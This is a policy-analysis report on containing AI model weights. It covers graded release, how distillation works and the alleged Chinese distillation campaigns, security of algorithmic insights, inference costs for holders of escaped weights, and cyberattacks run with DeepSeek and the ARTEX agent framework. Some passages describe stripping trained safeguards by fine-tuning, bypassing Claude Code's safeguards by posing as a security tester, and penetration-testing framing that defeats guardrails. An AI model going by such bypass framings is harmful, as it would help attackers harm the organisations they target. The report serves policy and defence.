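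The harm in this example must also come from the release itself. Withholding a model prevents very little harm if an equally dangerous one is already online. The releases that matter most for containment are those that are more capable than any existing open model, as Kimi K3 was in July.

Graded release is a middle position between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Özcan and colleagues propose that how openly a developer releases a model should depend on a rigorous assessment of that model, and that developers should publish weights only if they have credible evidence that they can keep the risks down. Anyone could still download weaker models. A developer might first run a more capable model only on its own servers, then give access to selected researchers or defenders, and publish the weights after the tests were complete and organisations had fixed the flaws the model could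 find.

Developers already practise parts of graded release. OpenAI published a weaker model than the one it sold, Tencent removed abilities before release, and Z.ai warned affected organisations first. Moonshot launched K3 eleven days before the date it had promised for releasing the weights, which gave two government institutes enough time to complete a preliminary test. A graded release system would require such a test and make the release of the weights depend on the result.

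Developers have to keep the weights on secure servers during the intermediate stages of release, since weights shared only with selected users can leak as quickly as LLaMA's did. Those users can work with a hosted model instead, though this somewhat limits their research.

The tests would also have to measure dangerous skills directly, because a compute threshold would miss many of these models. The grades would need to be binding on developers that publish model weights. The White House's voluntary framework for checking frontier models for cyber risk reportedly covers certain closed models and, so far, no open ones. A closed developer that follows it delays its product, while a competitor can publish a similar open model a few months later without any review.

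## Copying a model's abilities without its weights

Even if every developer kept its weights secure and published none of them, a competitor could still copy a model's abilities. It could pay for access to the model, collect its answers and train another model on them, or it could find out how the developer built the model and build a similar one. Both methods involve training, so controls on training compute could limit them.

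### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer first chooses tasks that the teacher does better than the student, such as programming problems. It sends these to the teacher, preferably asking for the reasoning as well as the answer, and discards poor responses. It then trains the student to predict the teacher's text token by token, as a model learns to predict ordinary text. Finally, it tests the student on new tasks and collects more examples where the student is still weak.

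The dataset can be small. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translating them with another OpenAI model. This gave them 10,750 examples for further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a November 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times.

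A student can learn more from each answer if it also sees the teacher's probabilities. Before writing a token, the teacher calculates how likely every possible token is. If it gives "cat" 70% and "dog" 20%, the text may show only "cat", while the probabilities show that "dog" was also reasonable. Companies that sell access to a model often return only text. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a partial remedy. The student writes its own answers, a second network learns to rate them against the teacher's, and the student trains to raise its ratings. This lets the student correct its own mistakes, which might never appear in the teacher's answers.

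### What a student learns

Distillation works well on narrow tasks with clear answers. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) used Google's Gemma-2 models, with 9 billion and 27 billion weights, to teach smaller Qwen2.5 models to reason step by step. The students improved on all five selected tasks, including sorting words and tracking shuffled objects. On four of the five, the larger teacher's students did at least as well as the smaller teacher's.

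Other behaviour transfers less evenly. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), researchers trained teachers on questions from GPQA, a difficult science test, and then distilled them into students. Every student's GPQA score rose, even when the student had trained only on number sequences from the teacher. The researchers also trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a hidden trigger. Students picked up this habit only weakly from the teacher's text, but much more strongly from its probability scores.

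Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the teacher's protections. A distiller that asks only about programming will collect few examples of the teacher refusing to help with a weapon, so the student has little chance to learn to refuse. The experiment on refusals supports this warning only indirectly, because it used an artificial trigger.

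The GPQA result is also a reason to be careful with students' benchmark scores. If a teacher was trained on the test questions, its students can score higher without being better at science. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a student can also match its teacher's main score while losing other abilities that made the teacher reliable. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites findings that distillation can change a model's social biases in ways that standard performance measures miss. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the benefits "very jagged". A developer with no training method of its own for a skill can gain a lot from a little data, but may gain much less on other skills.

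Developers may also be able to make their models harder to copy. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) describes adjusting teacher models so that they still answer well but students trained on their answers perform badly. One adjusted Gemma teacher scored 78% on a multiple-choice test of common sense, while its student scored 9%, worse than guessing. The researchers had adjusted the teacher only on mathematics, so the damage spread well beyond that subject. A real distiller might avoid this, though, by testing the data on a small student first or mixing answers from several teachers.

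### Evidence of large-scale distillation

Anthropic has published the most detailed counts of this kind of copying. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In June it accused Alibaba of running a larger campaign through almost 25,000 accounts, Eastland reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*. That campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

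| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Software engineering, long tasks |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies used resellers that spread requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. DeepSeek's requests included asking Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed, which would produce training data for a reasoning model. According to Lawfare, Google also reported an attack in February that involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

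The US government has made similar accusations. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo about "industrial-scale campaigns" in April. In September, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that Z.AI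 alone had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026.

The advisory lists the American models that each company used but gives no evidence, and some of its dates conflict with the models' release dates. It includes GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and DeepSeek had released R1 early that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they don't say. They also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 is newer than the Mythos Preview of April 2026, and Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot could have used that data only in the last months of K3's development.

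Reuters found public evidence of distillation on a smaller scale in a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then scoring and refining it and training smaller Qwen models on it. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents and trained a smaller model on those plans. Reuters concluded that distillation had moved from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. Chinese government documents encourage using distillation to spread AI through manufacturing, but contain no instruction to distil American models.

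According to The Straits Times, Chinese officials told American officials at meetings in Chengdu in July that distillation is a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific. The Chinese embassy called the April accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*.

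The officials are right about distillation itself, which even Anthropic calls widely used and legitimate. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, mentions that Zyphra uses it too. The American complaint is that the accused companies did it without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors, and the accused companies allegedly used false accounts to get around such terms.

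Published papers show that Chinese researchers and at least two large companies have trained models on the output of American models. The covert campaigns remain allegations, though Anthropic's claims are more specific than the government's. Anthropic says it linked accounts to companies through network addresses and request data, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic within 24 hours of a new Claude release. But outsiders can't check the logs, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the dispute. They also can't tell from the number of exchanges how many answers were used in training or how much they helped.

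Because of that last uncertainty, people disagree about why Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023 and have never taken the lead. Either learning from American models or having fewer chips could explain this pattern.

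Cutting off Chinese access to closed models would not end distillation. Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers. A distiller can run them privately and see all their output probabilities.

### The spread of algorithmic insights

A competitor can also copy the methods behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work on weights to these "algorithmic insights", defined as techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems. An insight might be a new network design, a way of cleaning training data, or a trick for making a finished model run faster.

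Insights are harder to guard than weights because they are in many places at once. The same training method may exist as code on laptops, in design documents and chat messages, and in the memories of everyone who worked on it. Someone can give away a valuable idea in a few sentences at a party. The transformer, the network design behind most current language models, rests on an idea compact enough to leak this way. Researchers found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

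The RAND team held a workshop with 20 experts in May 2025 and identified 44 attack vectors. Most come from RAND's list of attacks on weights, but six are specific to insights, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder, getting an employee to talk, and learning from former employees. The experts worried most about human sources. They thought even an amateur with a few days and $1,000 could use some vectors, such as exposed passwords or careless former staff.

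The report sets out five insight security levels, meant to defend against the same classes of attacker as SL1 to SL5. Each includes the measures for protecting weights at the corresponding SL and adds further measures.

| Level | Examples of what it adds for insights |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Monitoring of important computers, private copies of AI tools for internal tests |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, exit procedures for departing staff |
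| ISL3 | Formal compartments for separate projects, monitoring of insiders, no personal devices for research |
| ISL4 | Isolated networks, soundproofed and shielded rooms, travel rules, screening on leaving work areas |
| ISL5 | No one working across the most sensitive compartments, no remote work, living quarters on site |

The higher levels would be hard to fit with ordinary research, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects. The experts largely agreed on the first two levels. Those from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether some physical measures were worth the cost, while those from intelligence agencies mostly thought them essential for defending against states.

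Someone who steals a training method, unlike someone who steals weights, must still train a model, but can use the method for several generations of their own models. Applying the method requires enough chips, data and skilled engineers, although a thief without these could sell it to someone who has them.

### How much training compute copying still needs

Distilling a large set of answers takes little compute if the student model already exists. If Alibaba's alleged 28.8 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they would total about 58 billion tokens. By the six-operations rule, training a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro on them once would take 6 × 4.9 × 10^10 × 5.8 × 10^10, or 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP. That is less than 0.2% of the compute used for the model's original training, and it would stay below 2% even if the exchanges were ten times longer. The American developer's chips generate the answers,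 so the distiller uses none of its own compute for that step.

Training controls therefore do little to constrain a distiller who starts from a downloaded model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute and warns that distillation may keep capable models below regulatory thresholds. Under the EU's guidance, someone who modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties when the extra training reaches one-third of the original compute. The distiller's extra training would be far below that.

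A distiller needs far more compute if it also has to build the student model. V4-Pro's original training took roughly 10^25 FLOP, and a teacher's answers don't replace that stage. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that using distillation during original training produced gains of at most 4.3% in accuracy on later tasks. Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls because doing it at scale requires advanced chips. The calculation above suggests that those chips are needed mainly for building a strong student and for any further training, and much less for the copying.

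Much of that further training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks with checkable answers and learns from the attempts that succeed. The Zyphra developer argues that distilled data mostly prepares a model for this stage, which produces the real leaps in ability. But distillation can sometimes replace reinforcement learning. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) cites Alibaba's finding that distilling its small Qwen3 models took about a tenth of the GPU hours of reinforcement learning and gave better results. A teacher model can correct every token, while reinforcement learning gives one score for a whole attempt. The saving comes from needing fewer updates, since each update takes the same number of passes through the networks with either method, according to *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026).

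Cutting the compute for reinforcement learning to a tenth saves only part of a model's total training compute. If reinforcement learning accounts for a share r of the total, the developer still needs 1 − 0.9r of the original compute, which is 91% when r is 10% and 55% when r is 50%. Alibaba's student models could also learn from their teacher's probabilities, so a competitor that sees only text may save less.

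Someone who steals algorithmic insights still has to train a model, but needs less compute. If a year of algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed to a third, a thief with all of that year's insights could replace a training run of 10^26 FLOP with one of 3.3 × 10^25. The new run would fall below California's threshold but remain above the EU's.

Copying may save more compute on experiments than on the final training run. Epoch AI found that final runs made up a minority of research and development compute at three companies, including MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai). A company that learns from others' results should need fewer failed experiments, so final runs should make up a larger share of its compute. MiniMax did use a relatively large share on final runs, but Z.ai did not, and Epoch considers the evidence inconclusive. Compute thresholds apply to one model at a time, so they would not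 capture these savings. Chip controls limit a company's whole supply of compute, so savings on experiments would weaken them. The limits can still be tight. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

Headline training costs don't show how much distillation saves. DeepSeek's widely quoted $5.6 million covered only the final production run of V3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and cite an estimate that the company spent well over $500 million on hardware. The three American agencies add that the figure omitted the true cost of distilled data. A better test would be to train the same large model with and without a stronger model's answers and compare the compute needed to reach the same ability. No developer appears to have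 published such a comparison at the scale of a frontier model.

However much distillation saves, the student model's weights are as easy to copy as any others. If the first distiller publishes them, nobody else needs to repeat the queries or the training.

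## What someone holding escaped weights can do

Someone with a private copy of a model can run it, retrain it to behave differently, and give it new abilities. Retraining is often cheap, but running the model takes computing time and money every time, so the holder's supply of chips limits how much they can do with the copy.

### Why stolen weights could become less valuable

Toby Ord, of the University of Oxford, argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that stolen and published weights may lose value because developers are changing how they improve their models. When he wrote, the leading companies had reportedly gained little from scaling up pre-training, the main training run, much beyond the size of GPT-4. OpenAI had also shown that its o1 model did better on hard mathematics when it used more computation on each question. The developer can't do this computation in advance,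 so whoever runs the model needs enough computing power to do it for every question.

Ord suggests as a rule of thumb that ten times more inference is worth about as much as five times more training. By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times its usual inference would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

If training stayed at the GPT-4 level while the inference for each task grew a hundredfold, a thief who took the weights would save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model. Ord estimates that this cost falls about fourfold a year as chips and methods improve, so weights that would save a thief $100 million today would save about $6 million in two years. The thief would still have to pay for a hundred times more inference, which at the scale of a leading company would cost far more than the training they had avoided. Published weights would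 also become less attractive to legitimate users and less dangerous if misused.

This conclusion depends on the extra computation taking place when people use the model. Developers can also do it during training, as Ord explains, by letting a model work on problems at great length, distilling its answers into a new model, and repeating the cycle. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in this way. Without its search through possible moves, the finished network still played at roughly the level of a human professional. If language models improve like this, the benefit of the computation ends up in the weights, and a thief gets it without having to repeat the computation.

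Ord also values stolen weights by the training cost they save. This makes sense for a thief who could have trained a similar model. A criminal group couldn't, and a state under chip controls might be unable to buy enough chips at any price. Stolen weights would give them a model they could not otherwise have, which could be worth far more to them than the training cost.

### Three holders of the same weights

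To see how much inference costs limit someone who holds a model's weights, suppose three holders have DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The first rents a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips, the second rents a hundred such servers, and the third is a government with a national cluster of 100,000 chips.

SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* measured 2,178 tokens a second per chip when each user received 30 tokens a second. The cloud company Nebius has charged $8.50 an hour for a B200 since 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. At those rates, one chip handles 188 million tokens a day for $204.

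The number of agents is harder to estimate. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays real programming sessions of up to 200 steps and counts how many agents a system can serve at once without slowing down too much. NVIDIA published results from this test for V4-Pro, in which each chip in its newest GB300 racks served 57.5 agents and each older H200 chip served 1.4.

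| Holder | Chips | Rent a day (B200) | Tokens a day (B200) | Agents on H200s | Agents on GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One server | 8 | $1,600 | 1.5 billion | 11 | – (sold in racks of 72) |
| A hundred servers | 800 | $163,000 | 150 billion | 1,100 | 46,000 |
| National cluster | 100,000 | $20 million | 19 trillion | 140,000 | 5.8 million |

The model reads about eight in nine of these tokens and writes the rest. The agent counts are rough because NVIDIA tuned the software for its newest chips, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200s itself and thinks they could perform better. NVIDIA also gives a minimum speed of 30 tokens a second per agent, while Artificial Analysis lists 20 for its slowest tier.

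The rents are list prices for customers without a long contract. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) gives a market rate of $5.50 to $5.80 an hour for a B200 in August, and SemiAnalysis assumes $1.73 to $2.60. A government that owns its chips pays for the hardware and electricity instead.

The H200 serves so few agents because it has too little memory. An agent's session can exceed 100,000 tokens, and each session takes up its own space in the chip's memory. SemiAnalysis's *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* found that the H200 could match some newer chips on performance per dollar with few users, but fell behind when many shared it. An agent costs about $93 a day on an H200 and $4 on a GB300 at full load and Nebius's prices, assuming the GB300 rents for as much as the similar B300. Older chips are therefore less of a handicap to someone who wants a few agents than to someone who wants thousands.

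Older chips can also be rented in China. Shanghai Metals Market's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up, H200 long-term contract leasing exceeds 130,000* lists a server with eight H200s at 132,000 yuan (roughly $19,000) a month on a five-year contract.

### Which uses the cost limits

Inference costs hardly limit a harmful act that needs only a few runs. AI agents read about 1.4 billion tokens in one intrusion that CrowdStrike studied in October 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The single server in the table could process that many tokens in a day for about $1,500.

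The real cost may have been much lower, because agents reread the same long history at every step and a server can keep the processed text in memory. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Chip comparison*, one B300 doing this kind of work handled 63,313 tokens a second. At that speed, it would process 1.4 billion tokens in about six hours, for about $60. Attackers already pay far more for software. According to The Straits Times' *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*, a small Chinese start-up charged groups of hackers 300,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $40,000 to $70,000) for its tools.

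A holder can also use far more inference than usual on a single question. If an answer normally takes 1,000 tokens, 10,000 times the usual inference is 10 million tokens. The single server could generate these in about an hour and a half for $100, if the model can split the work into parallel attempts. By Ord's rule, this would help about as much as 600 times more training compute.

In practice, many methods stop helping long before that point. Ord adds that extra inference helps most when answers can be checked objectively, as in mathematics and programming. Hacking is similar, because an attacker can see whether an attack worked. Biological designs are harder to check without a laboratory, so extra inference may help less with them.

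Costs matter much more to a government that wants to monitor a whole population. If a billion people each wrote 1,000 tokens of messages a day, reading them all with V4-Pro would take about 660 of the servers and cost $1.1 million a day. Keeping 100,000 research agents running would take about 71,000 H200s, or 1,700 GB300 chips. If each agent needed a hundred times more inference, as in Ord's scenario, it would take 174,000 GB300s. A state with stolen weights but few advanced chips could therefore carry out selected operations, but could not run a large automated research programme.

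The cost of inference also seems to influence which models attackers choose. By August 2026 the Taiwanese security company TeamT5 had seen no attack that used Kimi K3, and its researchers believed the model was too expensive for hackers to run. Benchmark results in Morph's *InferenceX, explained* support this. At about 150 tokens a second per user, a B300 handled nearly six times as many tokens with V4-Pro as with K3. However, K3's weights had been public for only a few weeks, so attackers had not had long to adopt it.

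The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) describes an FBI alert of 13 November, which found that attackers using one popular hacking program mostly chose DeepSeek's small Flash models, partly because they were cheap. Cost led these attackers to a less powerful model but did not stop them. Amazon found other hackers who avoided paying by stealing credentials for AI services, which they used to run agents that searched for more credentials.

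### Removing the safeguards

Developers of closed models rely partly on filters on their own servers that check questions and answers. A thief who copies only the weights does not get these filters. A developer can publish filters along with a model's weights, but users can trivially switch them off, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* points out. The only safeguards left are those the developer has trained into the model, such as refusing dangerous requests.

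This training offers little protection against someone who can retrain the model. The institute wrote in 2025 that users could undo existing methods for suppressing harmful abilities in minutes, with just dozens of examples. It described tamper-resistant training, which is meant to survive such attempts, as an area for future progress.

Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data works better than adding defences afterwards. In experiments by the institute, the University of Oxford and the research group EleutherAI, it was more than ten times as effective at resisting malicious retraining, and it did not significantly reduce performance. This makes sense because someone retraining a filtered model has to teach it a subject it never learned, rather than just remove its tendency to refuse.

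However, sorting enough text to train a large model is expensive and error-prone, and a determined holder of the weights can still train the missing skill back in. The institute therefore recommends that, before a developer publishes a model, auditors retrain it to find out how dangerous a user could make it.

A developer also has to decide whether to filter the training data before the main training run. A company that expects to keep its weights secure may leave in information about software flaws or diseases so that the model can help defenders and scientists. It may then rely on access rules to keep the model from others. If the weights are stolen, the thief gets a model trained on all of this information. A stolen closed model could therefore be more dangerous than an equally capable model whose developer had prepared it for publication.

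In 2026 the leading open models, including K3, often had weak safeguards, so attackers had little to remove. According to the FBI, DeepSeek's Flash models had no observable guardrails when users presented a task as penetration testing, an authorised attempt to break into a system.

### How old weights gain new abilities

Even a careful audit can use only the techniques that exist at the time. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys techniques that improve finished models, such as giving them tools, better prompts or a little further training. It expresses each gain as the increase in original training compute that would have raised the benchmark score by the same amount. That increase was more than fivefold for most techniques and more than twentyfold for some.

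By this measure, a fivefold gain could make a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU's threshold, perform some tasks as well as one trained with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The gains from several techniques don't simply multiply, because two techniques may fix the same weakness.

A later experiment shows how quickly this can happen. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B, which Alibaba had published in September 2024, on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, which would cost about $30 at Nebius's current price. The new model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on some competition mathematics, and making it reason for longer raised its score further, up to a point.

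A thousand examples are too few to teach much mathematics, so most of the knowledge was probably already in Qwen's weights. Someone who tested Qwen when it came out would have underestimated what people could do with the same weights about four months later. The same approach would presumably do less for a model that lacked that knowledge.

New software can also make a model more useful without changing its weights. ARTEX, the hacking program in the FBI alert, contains no model of its own. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, it gives a model a way to run commands, a shared record of what its agents have found, and a planner that divides an intrusion into tasks. The FBI says attackers were using ARTEX by August 2026. SemiAnalysis was testing V4-Pro in June, so anyone who had kept a copy since then could connect it to ARTEX.

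Old weights can also become cheaper to run. NVIDIA says that its GB300 racks serve up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200, and Artificial Analysis saw the software for running V4-Pro improve almost daily. Rising GPU rents have offset some of these savings. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives figures showing that rents rose by 160% for the H200 and 120% for the B200 between January and September 2026. The August market data show a much smaller rise for the B200, from just under $5 to less than $6.

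A developer or government therefore can't determine on the day a model's weights escape how dangerous they will be. Ord expects weights to lose value as it becomes cheaper to train an equivalent model, but new techniques may let the same weights do more each year. The danger can also fall as software companies repair the flaws that an old model can find and attackers move on to better models. New techniques matter most if the danger depends on a fixed level of skill, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen. Human bodies stay vulnerable to pathogens, so an old model that reaches that level remains dangerous.

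### Misuse so far

The clearest evidence of misuse comes from hacking. On 17 October 2026 a group that CrowdStrike links to China and calls Vapor Panda began using ARTEX, a system that ran mostly on a DeepSeek model, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. Over the next 11 days the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telephone companies, and American defence and semiconductor firms. A human operator set the goals and stepped in at important decisions.

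According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), CrowdStrike said the group had compromised about 140 of its targets. That figure includes cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence. CrowdStrike's own report confirms that the attackers were active inside nine organisations.

Vapor Panda could already break into computers without AI. CrowdStrike had tracked the group since 2021, and most of its techniques in October were familiar. The agents made it faster and let it attack more organisations at once. A human hacker typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. CrowdStrike judged that the agents probably let one operator try more techniques on more targets than they could by hand, according to The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026). Without the agents, the group would presumably have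 needed more people or attacked fewer targets.

The attackers may not have needed DeepSeek's weights. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* reports only that the group may have cut its costs by running models itself. If the group used DeepSeek's own service instead, DeepSeek could have closed its account.

The attackers might also have managed with closed models, since ARTEX's documentation suggests that it can connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. TeamT5 found that another Chinese group had used Anthropic's Claude Code inside a Taiwanese technology company, after getting past its safeguards by posing as a security-testing engineer. In a separate campaign that Deepwatch describes, suspected Chinese state hackers used V4-Pro for reasoning and Claude Code to carry out commands. DeepSeek's main advantages for attackers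 seem to be its low price and how rarely it refuses. TeamT5's chief analyst said that Western models were highly sought-after but took much more effort to bypass.

Less skilled attackers may gain new abilities as well as speed. The FBI warned that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations, citing attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. CrowdStrike thought one person in China was probably responsible, according to iTnews. The published accounts don't name the model used, so the attacks are weak evidence about open weights in particular.

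Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* describes an earlier, less successful case, in which a man in Zhuhai, China, connected a DeepSeek model to an open-source agent in May 2026. The agent found flaws and tried to exploit three by itself, but failed each time. The man stole some data by hand, but never gained full control of any intended target.

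TeamT5 says that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI. The increase doesn't show how many of the additional attacks AI caused, and TeamT5 couldn't always tell which model a group had used. Like CrowdStrike, TeamT5 also earns its money from security work. Still, the FBI's warning and Amazon's observations are consistent with its claim.

The developer of ARTEX made its code unavailable on 8 October after reports of abuse, but other people had already copied it. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet.

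Defenders can still detect these attacks. The security company Kaspersky, which studied a campaign that used a similar tool, says the model runs on the attacker's side, while the victim's computers receive familiar commands. Existing security software can recognise those commands if it covers the whole network. But defenders have less time to respond. The FBI says some ARTEX intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

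## What training controls still achieve after weights escape

When a model's weights escape, a government loses most of its influence over that model but keeps its influence over models not yet trained. Suppose thieves copy a model in January and the developer starts training a successor in March. The successor still needs thousands of chips in a large data centre. If the run crosses a threshold, the developer has to report it, test the new model and protect its weights. A regulator can also cite the January theft to demand better security before the new run finishes.

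The developer can no longer restrict who uses the stolen January model, monitor its use or recall it. Recall can fail even when a developer changes its mind quickly. In March 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 turning Meta's LLaMA into a model called Alpaca, then took it offline because of safety concerns. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 3* notes that the instructions for recreating Alpaca are on GitHub, so anyone with LLaMA's weights can rebuild it.

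Some work done under oversight is still useful after the weights escape. The developer has the same weights as the thief, so it can keep testing them as new techniques appear and warn people the stolen copy could harm. If it documented the model's dangerous skills before the theft, defenders know what to prepare for.

Controls on future models become somewhat less effective after weights escape. Someone who has the weights can fine-tune them or use them to train another model, and may then reach a given ability with a training run too small for the rules to cover.

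### Oversight, denial and a halt after an escape

How much a government loses depends on what it wanted the controls to do and on how the weights got out. In each case below, its rules still apply to later large training runs.

| Aim | Secret theft by one state | Public leak | Open release after a lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Fails for the thief's copy. Other users still go through the developer. | Fails for everyone who downloads the model. | Works during the lag, then fails for that level of ability. |
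| Denial | Fails for this model if the thief is the targeted rival. Chip controls still limit how widely the rival can run it and what it can train next. | Fails for this model, and other rivals get it too. Chip controls have the same remaining effect. | Keeps the rival behind only for the length of the lag. Chip controls still limit what it can train next. |
| Halt on training | The size limit holds. Any ban on using the model fails for the thief. | The size limit holds. Any ban on use fails widely. | The size limit holds, while models below it spread. |

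A rival that steals one model still has to train or steal the next one. Epoch AI's best guess, in *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026), is that Chinese laboratories often run models on Chinese-made chips but rarely use them for the main training of large models. A Chinese rival could therefore run a stolen model partly on domestic chips, but would find it harder to train a successor without American ones.

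Chinese developers' progress gives a rough idea of how much chip controls still achieve when a rival can copy by other means, such as distillation. According to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that covers risks from AI, the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power, and the best Chinese models are about six and a half months behind the best American ones. It cites one estimate that the computing gap alone should put China about 13 months behind, and another that distillation closes roughly half of that gap. If these estimates are right, copying has roughly halved the American lead but not removed it. They are hard to check because nobody can observe how Chinese companies would have done without distillation.

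### How long a stolen copy keeps its value

A stolen model falls behind as developers train better ones. Open-weight models trailed the best closed models in general ability by about four months in early 2026, which gives a rough estimate of how long a secret theft provides an advantage. If a state steals the best closed model on the day of its release, and anyone can download an equal model four months later, the theft has given the state about four months of early access. A theft three months after release would have given it only one. Security that prevents the release-day theft delays the state's access by the same four months.

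This estimate is an inference from the lag, and nobody has measured the value of a theft directly. It also suggests that a thief who wants to stay ahead of public models has to keep stealing. If closed models improve steadily and the thief takes the newest one at regular intervals, each copy is better than any public model only until its age equals the lag.

| Time between thefts | Share of the time the thief is ahead of public models, with a 4-month lag | With a 7-month lag |
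|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 100% | 100% |
| 6 months | 67% | 100% |
| 12 months | 33% | 58% |
| 24 months | 17% | 29% |

An intruder who stays hidden in a developer's network may be able to copy each new version of a model with little extra effort. RAND found that most intrusions by advanced groups last for years, so a state might be able to do this. Finding the intruder can stop further thefts, though it doesn't recover the copies already taken. Once the thefts stop, even the latest stolen model will start to become outdated.

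Four months underestimates the thief's lead if the model is stolen before its release. If a developer spends three months testing a finished model, a thief who copies it on the first day of testing would have seven months before the public caught up.

The estimate also depends on other companies continuing to publish strong models. If Chinese developers stopped, as Alibaba has done with its flagship, a thief's advantage would last until someone else trained and released an equal model. A closed developer could also pull further ahead, for example by using its own models to speed up its research. In either case the lag would grow, making both theft and security more valuable.

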